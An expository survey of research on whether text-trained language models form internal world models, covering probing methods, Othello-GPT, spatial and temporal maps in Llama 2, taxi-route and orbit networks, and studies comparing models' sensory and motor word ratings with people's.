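In a complete mirror image of our universe, including its laws of physics, people who call themselves right-handed would write with what we call their left hands. Their letters would look reversed to us, but their books would contain the same letters in the same order. A model trained on their books would be identical to one trained on ours. The text contains no information about which universe it came from, so by the data-processing inequality the model can't contain any either.

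If the word "right" refers to anything for these two models, it refers to opposite sides, much as "water" refers to different substances for Chalmers's two identical thinkers. Someone who thinks a word's meaning is its conceptual role could say that "right" means the same thing in both models. But people who disagree about what the word means can still agree about what each model would do.

In conversation, neither model would have a problem. If the model trained on our books tells a visitor to turn left at the church, the visitor will find the station, because the visitor knows which way left is. The model could also write code that draws a cup to the left of a plate. It has learned from text that smaller horizontal coordinates are further left, and people build screens that follow this convention.

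The gap would matter if someone connected the model to two unlabeled motors, one that pushes left and one that pushes right. Asked to push a cup to the left, the model would guess wrong half the time. Telling it which motor is which would fix this and every similar mistake at once. Pavlick compares this to being lost in the woods, where a person who finds out which way north and east are immediately knows south and west as well. Up and down would be even easier, because a model with a height sensor could let go of the cup and see how the reading changed, having learned from text that dropped things move down.

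Many other physical failures have nothing to do with reference. When a text-only model can't tell which of two objects is heavier, or a robot holds a wet glass too loosely, the cause is missing information or poor use of it. Labelling one motor would not help with either problem, and the glass would need the same grip in the mirror universe.

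## Maps and game boards found inside text-trained models

Experiments can help show whether a text-trained model contains anything like a map of what its text describes. The model's answers alone cannot settle this, but researchers with a copy of the network can read every number it computes and change those numbers while it runs.

### Linear probes

When a language model processes the word "Cairo", each of its layers produces a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called activations. The numbers have no labels, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to read some property of the world from them. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

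ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and ŷ is the probe's reading, such as a latitude. Suppose a network has only three activations, and a latitude probe has weights of 20, −10 and 5 and a constant of 10. With invented activations, the probe would work like this.

| City | Activations | Reading | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 2.0, −0.5, 1.0 | 40 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 60 | 60 |
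| Cairo | 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 20 − 5 + 5 + 10 = 30 | 30 |
| Sydney | −2.0, 0.5, 0.4 | −40 − 5 + 2 + 10 = −33 | −34 |

To find the weights, researchers run the model on thousands of places whose latitudes (y) they know and minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

The first sum measures how far off the readings are. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of the sample. λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers then test the probe on places they left out of the fitting. A common score is R², which is 1 if every reading is perfect and 0 if the readings are no better than guessing the average latitude.

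### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe with enough weights can learn a task on its own, for example by memorising which vector belongs to Cairo. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on a real one and called the difference selectivity. A linear probe sorted words into parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that when selectivity is that low, a probe may be relying on something irrelevant.

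One control for a map probe is to shuffle the coordinates, so that Cairo might get Oslo's latitude. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) did this in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* and calculated how much smaller the probe's error was with the true coordinates. For example, if a probe missed by 5 degrees with the true latitudes and by 20 with the shuffled ones, its error would be three quarters smaller with the true ones. The researchers concluded that the models of the time had learned only a limited amount of geography.

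A control for a probe has to account for the specific shortcut that could raise the probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which internal states from step-by-step reasoning would help the model recover an answer when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well from a state's position in the reasoning alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls.

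Even a selective probe may read information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by changing the activations and letting the network finish its calculation. In the example above, they could raise the probe's reading for Cairo from 30 to 60 by adding 1.14, −0.57 and 0.29 to its three activations, the smallest change that achieves this. If the model then described Cairo's climate as similar to Norway's, it would be using something close to the latitude that the probe reads. If nothing changed, the model might be ignoring that information, or it might have another copy that the edit missed.

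### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. One player has black discs and the other has white. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only where each disc went, so a reader who wants to know a disc's current colour has to work out every capture since it was placed.

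Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Its vocabulary was 60 squares, and it was given no information about the rules or about which squares were neighbours. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

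The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, which was not much better than linear probes did on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter on an untrained network. The network therefore seemed to represent the board, but in a form too complicated for linear probes to read accurately.

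To test whether the network used this board, the researchers picked a square and changed the activations until the probe gave a different reading for it. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions scored against the same altered boards. For boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially convincing because the network could not have memorised moves for boards that never occur.

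The board representation had looked complicated because earlier probes were trained to identify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate. The network doesn't need to represent colours as such, because the same rules apply to both players. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights every turn, but its weights are fixed. So when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that nobody thought to look for.

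The simpler reading also made the model's representation of the board easier to edit. Nanda and his co-authors changed a disc's owner by adding a vector to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They erased a disc by adding a different vector, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

But the network's internal board does not explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the network's moves late in the game, so it probably uses both the board and shortcuts.

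Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on one unusual network. However, the models learned the board from lists of moves, which are far more regular than prose.

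### Places and dates in Llama 2

The best-known evidence from a model trained on ordinary text comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Llama 2, a family of text-only models, news headlines and the names of places, people and works of art, then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name or headline. The table shows how well the probes on the largest model did with names and headlines they had not been trained on.

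| What the probe read | Names in the dataset | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 |

More complicated probes did little better. Larger models had better maps, and Llama 2 did much better than Pythia, a family of models trained on less than a sixth as much text. The poor result for New York City makes sense if the map depends on how much people write about a place, since many of the names were schools, bridges and housing projects that few people outside the city mention.

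A probe could also produce a map from a model that has none. Suppose the model has one feature for being in France, another for being in Egypt, and so on. The probe could learn to turn the first into a latitude of 46 degrees and the second into 27, putting every town near the middle of its country, and the geography would then be in the probe. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured what fraction of places the probe put nearer to a town's true location than it put the town itself. This fraction would be 0.5 by chance. It was 0.07 when the probe had been trained on other places in the same country, and 0.16 when it had not. The probe tended to put the left-out countries in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned features of space, because the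 probe might still be combining features for regions that cross national borders.

They also found single neurons whose activity tracked place or date. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they fixed the value of one date neuron while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19…". Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted. This is direct evidence that the model uses the neuron to predict dates, though only in one kind of sentence. It does not show that the model would use its map to work out, say, which of two cities gets dark first.

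A probe needs thousands of labelled places partly because it has to learn how the model's coordinates correspond to ours. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could learn such a correspondence itself from a few examples. They described small grids in text, showed the model what a word such as "left" meant there, and tested it on related words such as "right". They did something similar with colours. Larger models could connect direction words to positions in the grid and in other layouts, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. This fits Pavlick's comparison with someone lost in the woods. But the grids were text, so the experiment did not test whether a model could do the same with a camera or a motor.

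An earlier experiment is closer to the example of the cup on the table. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave language models English descriptions of a series of actions in a small, artificial world. In 2021 they reported that probes could recover the state of that world after the actions much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this representation of the state a local world model, because there is no evidence that it helps explain what the model does with text about anything else.

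### The street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a network has a coherent map if the current position can be read from its internal state. They took the pickup and drop-off points of taxi trips in Manhattan, turned each trip into a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that imitated the effects of traffic, and a third from random walks. The real street map has 4,580 intersections.

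The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all their next turns were legal, between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. But making a legal next move may require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

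The researchers therefore looked further ahead. Two routes should allow exactly the same continuations if they reach the same intersection with the same destination, and different ones if they reach different intersections. Finally, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as if a street were closed, and checked whether the route still reached its destination.

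| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Treats the same place alike | Tells places apart | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| With traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

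Still, I would not treat the three networks as equally confused.

The test for treating the same place alike is strict, because a network fails if it allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. The random-walk network passed this test half the time, told places apart almost perfectly, and handled detours even when researchers replaced half its turns. The shortest-route network had no training examples of what to do after a wrong turn, and it usually got lost.

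The same difference appeared in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games treated identical boards alike 98% of the time, but the championship version almost never did. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with other legal ones, the random-game version still completed 99% of its games legally, while the championship version completed only 66%. Expert play covers a narrow set of positions, so a network can predict it without learning much about the rest of the board. Ordinary prose may have the same weakness, because people mostly write about sensible actions and seldom record what happens after a pointless one.

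Vafa and colleagues also tried a version of the test in English, giving language models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements open, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time, often accepting a further clue after one set and rejecting it after the other. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but it does show that a model can solve a puzzle in words without keeping consistent track of the possibilities.

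### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between the sun and a planet in terms of their masses and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn this law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's position written as a pair of tokens. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

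The researchers then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which trains the network a little further on a small new task and tests how it generalises, much like the transfer tests with crows and apes. A linear probe, by contrast, reads the network's activations. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should predict forces well after training on a few examples. This one predicted them badly, even for our own solar system.

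To see what rule the network was following, the researchers trained it on forces from many more systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when applied to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

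They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, though the task is easy for anyone who thinks of Newton's law. At two of the known points in the researchers' example, multiplying the outcome by the squared distance, r², gives about 0.0212. At the last point r² is about 657, so the missing outcome must be about 0.0000323. The models had learned from many documents that state the law, but they did not reliably apply it to numbers that weren't labelled as forces.

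In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network had to learn which bins were close together, and it only partly succeeded. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, which is too rough for calculating distances and therefore forces. Language models face a similar problem when a tokenizer splits numbers into tokens.

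Liu and colleagues then trained networks on plain coordinates, adding noise to make the networks more stable. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The networks with more positions also predicted better, so training for accurate prediction did not favor Newton's account over Kepler's.

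The two-position result is less impressive than it sounds. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Acceleration is proportional to force, so a network that is given only two positions and accurately predicts the next one has to compute something very close to the force. The experiment shows that such a network can represent a force, but the researchers had to arrange the task so that this was hard for the network to avoid.

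### A criterion for world models

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly as any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Almost every network described here would meet this definition, including one that only fits ellipses.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrated a more demanding criterion with a robot vacuum cleaner. The criterion's four conditions are the columns of the table below. The fit can be approximate, and the model need not explain all of the network's behaviour.

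| Network and property | Simple reading | Not already in the input | Not just the output | Affects behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT: who owns each disc | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 2: places and dates | Yes | Not shown | Probably | Shown for a date neuron |
| Taxi networks: current intersection | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not tested by editing |
| Original orbit network: force | Not found | – | – | – |
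| Two-position orbit network: force | Yes | Not tested | Doubtful | Not tested |

Othello-GPT has the strongest case, but the criterion applies only to who owns each disc, because the list of moves already shows which squares players have used. Llama 2's map is harder to judge. Word counts already contain some geography, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it would take more work to show that the network learned its map in their sense. The word counts also show that much of the geography was in the text to begin with, which is useful to anyone asking what text contains. The criterion does not apply to Patel and Pavlick's experiment or the seating puzzles, which tested answers rather than activations.

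The taxi networks show why the criterion is not enough to predict what a model will do. A probe could read the current intersection from their activations, but two of the three networks failed to give working routes after a few unexpected turns. These detours tested whether the networks had learned the effects of actions, which the criterion does not cover.

A practical test for everyday physics would need to check both a model's predictions and the effect of editing its activations. Suppose one story says that Ana put a cup on the shelf and then moved it to the table, and another says only that she put it on the table. If someone then knocks the table over, a model that tracks the cup's location should make the same predictions for both stories. If researchers edit the model's activations to put the cup back on the shelf, it should stop predicting that the cup will fall.

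## How well models know sight, smell, touch and movement from words

Researchers usually test what a model has learned about the senses by comparing its answers with people's, because no reference book lists facts such as how strongly soup smells. Psychologists have long asked people to rate words, for example by how much they experience soup through smell on a scale from 0 to 5, and a model can be given the same questions.

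A close match between a model's ratings and people's shows that text contains enough information to predict the ratings, but other evidence is needed to find out what kind of information that is. Someone who rates soup 4 for smell has presumably smelled some. A model may give the same rating because it has learned something about the smell, or only because it has learned that people tend to mention smell when they write about soup.

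### Rating words by sense and body part

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave two such questionnaires to four models. The first came from the Glasgow Norms, in which 829 people rated words for general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a thing is. The researchers call these qualities non-sensorimotor because the questions don't mention a particular sense or movement. The second came from the Lancaster Norms, in which 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hand or foot. About 4,442 words appear in both sets. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned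 from images.

The models at first responded to the Lancaster questions by saying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing. People had rated their own experience, so the models were answering a slightly different question. They were predicting what people would report, which they could do quite well just from patterns in how people talk.

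Xu and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of individual people, then compared those people's answers with each other. The table gives the number of questions on which a model's agreement with people was not significantly lower than people's agreement with each other.

| Kind of question | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities (7 questions) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 16 of 28 |
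| Senses (6 questions) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement (5 questions) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and movement. A difference can also fail to reach significance because there is too little data to detect it. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for each general quality and only 105 or 196 for each sense or movement, so shortfalls should have been easier to detect on the general qualities. They found the fewest shortfalls there, which makes the decline more convincing.

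The standard is fairly low because individual people have odd opinions about words. A model that always gives a typical answer can agree with individual people more than they agree with each other, and GPT-4 did so for touch, sight and actions with the hand and arm. These models are also several generations old, so the table is better evidence of what the text-only models of 2023 had learned from text than of how much knowledge text contains.

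### Comparing the relations between words

Looking at one question at a time can miss how words relate to each other. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, checks whether the same words are close together in two whole sets of ratings. Each word's ratings form a vector, and the distance between two words is the straight-line distance between their vectors. The invented ratings below are for smell and hearing, in that order.

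| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Soup | 4, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Bell | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Distance from coffee to soup | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Distance from soup to bell | 5 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Distance from coffee to bell | 5.7 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| RSA score against people | | 1 | 0.5 |

The score is a rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Model A gets a perfect score even though its ratings differ from people's on every word, because, like people, it puts coffee closest to soup and farthest from the bell. Model B matches people exactly on two of the three words but rates soup as something one mostly hears, so it puts soup near the bell. With 4,442 words there are nearly ten million pairs, though each person rated only some of the words.

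Xu and colleagues ran this analysis separately for the general qualities, the senses and movement. Both families of models were most similar to people on the general qualities. The two GPT models were nearly as similar on the senses (about 0.02 lower) but much less similar on movement (about 0.21 lower). The two Google models were a little over 0.2 lower on both.

Models may know less about movement partly because people rarely describe it in detail. Someone who writes that they picked up a cup doesn't say what their shoulder did. Xu and colleagues also raise the possibility that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

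The questions about movement may also be harder to answer consistently. For *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), people rated 112 ambiguous words in 448 sentences, where "market" could mean a fish market, which has a smell, or a stock market, which doesn't. One person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.64 for the senses but only about 0.5 for actions. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at between 0.45 and 0.75, and the correlations were also higher for the senses. If people disagree about how much they experience a market with their torso, no model can match their ratings closely. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues took people's disagreement into account and the models still did worst on movement.

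GPT-4 did better when the question was more definite. Its ratings of how much people experience things with the hand and arm correlated with people's ratings at 0.66, compared with 0.88 for a related set of ratings about grasping. It is easier to say whether one could grasp a thing than to say what it means to experience a habit with one's arm.

### Colours and musical notes

A model could know that people see colour without knowing that orange looks more like red than like blue. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested knowledge of such similarities in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of two colours, sounds or tastes and asked how similar the two were. The prompts gave colours as web colour codes and musical notes as frequencies, and each prompt included three examples with people's ratings.

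The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colours, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a trumpet. For consonants, two groups of people agreed with each other only at 0.63, so the model came close to the level of human agreement.

The researchers then drew maps from the similarity ratings, placing similar items close together. GPT-4's colours formed the familiar colour wheel. GPT-3's notes formed a spiral, in which each full turn is an octave. The pitch of a note in semitones, p, depends on its frequency in hertz, f:

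p = 12 log₂(f / 440) + 69

In MIDI numbering, which counts semitones, a note of 440 hertz is 69 and a note of 880 hertz is 81, so they are 12 semitones, or one octave, apart. A note of 831 hertz is one semitone closer to the 440-hertz note, but Western listeners hear the 880-hertz note as more similar to it, and the models also rated it as more similar.

A model can judge that notes an octave apart sound alike without having heard them. It can calculate that 880 is twice 440 and apply the rule, found in music textbooks, that such notes sound alike. When asked for reasons, GPT-4 mentioned octaves in 10 of the 13 comparisons in which the second frequency was double the first. To check whether the models were just looking up notes in a memorised table, the researchers shifted each frequency slightly so that it no longer matched a standard note. GPT-4's judgments then had a correlation of 0.95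 with people's. This rules out a simple lookup, but GPT-4 could still have combined a calculation with a rule from a book.

A model could estimate how similar two colours are by comparing the numbers in their colour codes. But GPT-4 did almost as well when it got colour names instead, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was still 0.53 when it got only the words people associated with each colour, not the colour itself. GPT-4 therefore seems to have learned much of the colour wheel from how people use colour words.

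*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the internal vectors for colour words in three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distances roughly match how different colours look to people. The models were trained only on text and were given no colour codes in the test. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and a linear map from the vectors to the coordinates both showed a significant correspondence, which was closer on average for warm colours than for cool ones. The study covered just 18 colour terms, so it is evidence of a rough correspondence.

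A good map of this kind shows that a model has learned how colours relate to each other. People born blind can also learn many of these relations, but this does not show that they know what red looks like.

### Whether images help with sight

The two main studies disagree about what a model gains from pictures. Xu and colleagues calculated how closely people's answers to each of 18 questions followed their answers about sight. The link was strong for how easy a thing is to picture (a correlation of 0.69) and absent for taste (0.01). The strength of this link explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. They took this as evidence that learning from images helps with sight and closely related qualities.

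Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over other models was not specific to sight. Its correlations were higher than the other models' average by 0.15 for colours, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. They suggest that GPT-4 had learned more from text. GPT-4 also did no better when shown pictures of the colours. Its correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.84 when given colour codes, although the picture version did not include the three solved examples.

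Differences between the tasks could explain much of this disagreement. Pictures show which things people look at and what they do with them, which helps in rating how visual a word is. Text already contains good information about how similar two colours are, and all the GPT models had correlations above 0.6 on that task, so pictures may have had little to add.

The studies also measured improvement differently. Marjieh and colleagues subtracted one correlation from another, while Xu and colleagues first converted each correlation, r, with a standard formula:

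z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The conversion makes gains near the top of the scale count for more. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation for concreteness rose from 0.71 to 0.93, a gain of 0.77 after conversion. A rise from 0.30 to 0.52 is just as large before conversion, but only 0.27 after it. Since GPT-4 scored very high on some questions closely linked to sight, the formula enlarged its gains there. But this enlargement doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Converting Marjieh and colleagues' figures in the same way gives GPT-4 a gain of about 0.37 for colours and 0.59 for pitch, so sight still has no special advantage in those figures.

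Making a text-only model larger can also improve it most on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) collected ratings from 21 models, including two sizes of the text-only Llama 3.1. On questions about the senses, the smaller Llama's ratings had a correlation of −0.16 with people's, and the larger one's had a correlation of 0.73. On questions about emotions, thoughts and other internal states, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.75. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 could therefore have come partly from size or better training on text. Comparing two commercial models that differ in many ways can't separate these causes.

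### Names, made-up words and photographs

Some evidence suggests that ratings mainly measure knowledge of words. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on 1,010 questions about smell, such as whether a substance has any odour and which of two substances is more pleasant. The best configuration got 64.4% right. Guessing would have got roughly a third right, since about half the questions had only two possible answers.

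Each question came in two versions, one with the substance's name and one with a notation for its molecular structure. The models scored about 7 percentage points higher on average with names. Two mirror-image forms of carvone, for example, smell different, one of spearmint and the other of caraway. A model that has seen each form's name next to the name of its smell can answer without knowing how structure affects smell. The gap mostly shows that the models remember what people have written about particular substances. It is not evidence that they lack experience with smells, because people can't smell a molecular notation either.

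*Words that make SENSE* (2026) uses made-up words. A program that had learned to predict sensory ratings from word vectors rated each made-up word, and the researchers compared its ratings with how often people picked the word for a given sense. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.18 for smell, and the result for smell was not significant. None of these words refers to anything, so both the people and the program must have relied on how the words sound or look. A program's rating can therefore match people's even when it contains no information about a thing.

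This makes it hard to separate language from the senses. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience is already embedded in language. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) addresses this question by trying to predict people's ratings from simple word vectors and testing the predictions on words left out of the fitting. The simple vectors have an advantage over a large model because they contain nothing learned from images and could not have memorised the published ratings.

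A stronger test compares a model's knowledge of words with people's judgments of pictures. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Llama 3 that had been trained only to predict text, without people's ratings of its answers. They gave it short descriptions of objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for the moon, and used its internal vectors to calculate how similar the objects were. They then compared these similarities with the choices of people who saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out.

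The model's vectors predicted people's choices correctly 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the highest possible score was about 68% because people don't always agree. The vectors also predicted people's ratings of things like the size and speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 such scales. The model had therefore learned something about objects that affects how people sort pictures of them, which is more than a habit of filling in questionnaires about words.

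The largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape. A model can learn how colours relate to each other, as in the colour wheel, without learning what colour a particular object is. The test was also somewhat unfair to the model, because people can group a cup with a frog if the cup in the photograph is green, but the description of a cup won't mention its colour.

### Available knowledge and unprompted use

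All these tests specify what the model should consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also ran an open-ended test, in which they gave models an abstract noun and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. For "art", a person might think of creativity, a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. They sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. They then checked whether each kind came up for the same nouns in the models' answers as in people's.

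The 21 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none had a correlation with people above about 0.37. The researchers estimated that two groups of people would agree at about 0.97. The leading models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions less. Overall, they mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

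The result was very different when the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how much they relate a word to colour or emotion. The best correlation with human ratings was about 0.76. *The Grounding Gap* gives the human ceiling for this task as 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix. If 0.78 is right, the best model nearly reached the ceiling.

The method may explain part of the gap in free description. The people in that experiment answered in German about German words, while the models got English translations. A second experiment avoided this problem, but again no model scored much above a third, against a human ceiling of 0.91. Another difference is that the ceiling compares one group of people with another, while asking a model ten times is more like asking one person ten times, and nobody measured how well one person would do. The researchers think the gap is specific to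 abstract words, but the best model in the second experiment reached only 0.53 on concrete words, so the gap seems to be wider.

Still, the contrast between the two tasks illustrates the difference between available knowledge, which a model can give when a question points to it, and spontaneously used knowledge, which affects what the model does without such a question. A model that says wet glasses are slippery when asked has that knowledge available. But it may then write instructions for clearing a table that tell someone to carry four wet glasses in one hand, which suggests that it did not use the knowledge.

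The distinction also helps explain some low ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, began with GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings for the senses and movement had an RSA score of 0.19 against people's. After further training on people's ratings of English words, it scored 0.72 on other words. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English score to 0.58. Numerical ratings of 2,358 words can't describe how coffee smells, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The training probably taught it which knowledge the task required and how people use the scale. Training it on similar information as questions and answers hardly improved its ratings, so what it learned was tied to the form of the task.

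Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two models from Google's Gemma family. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Just before the models listed a word's properties, the activity of some features correlated with people's ratings of that word, with the best correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. These correlations are probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best match from many candidates. But they suggest that the information is active inside the model during free description, even though it doesn't shape the answer as it would for a person. Xu, Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that models may not use their human-like concepts when they produce ordinary text.

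Because of reporting bias, a model tends to leave the same obvious things out of a description that people do, so an omission doesn't prove that the model has ignored something. Finding out whether the model uses the knowledge requires looking at a decision that depends on it, such as how many glasses to carry at once.

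## What images and video add to a text-trained model

Researchers can test what text leaves out by training a model on text, adding pictures, and seeing what improves. If a model still can't do something after learning from any kind of text but can do it after seeing pictures, the text probably lacked the necessary information. If a different mix of text improves the model's answers about pictures, some of the information it needed was in text.

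### Changing the text before adding pictures

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Junlin Han and others trained many language models on different mixes of text, usually using models with 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of text. They then attached a vision encoder, a network already trained to turn pictures into vectors, and trained a small network to translate those vectors for the language model. They trained the combined system on questions about pictures and tested it on 16 sets of visual questions. Only the text differed in the main comparisons, so any differences in the scores came from the text or from chance.

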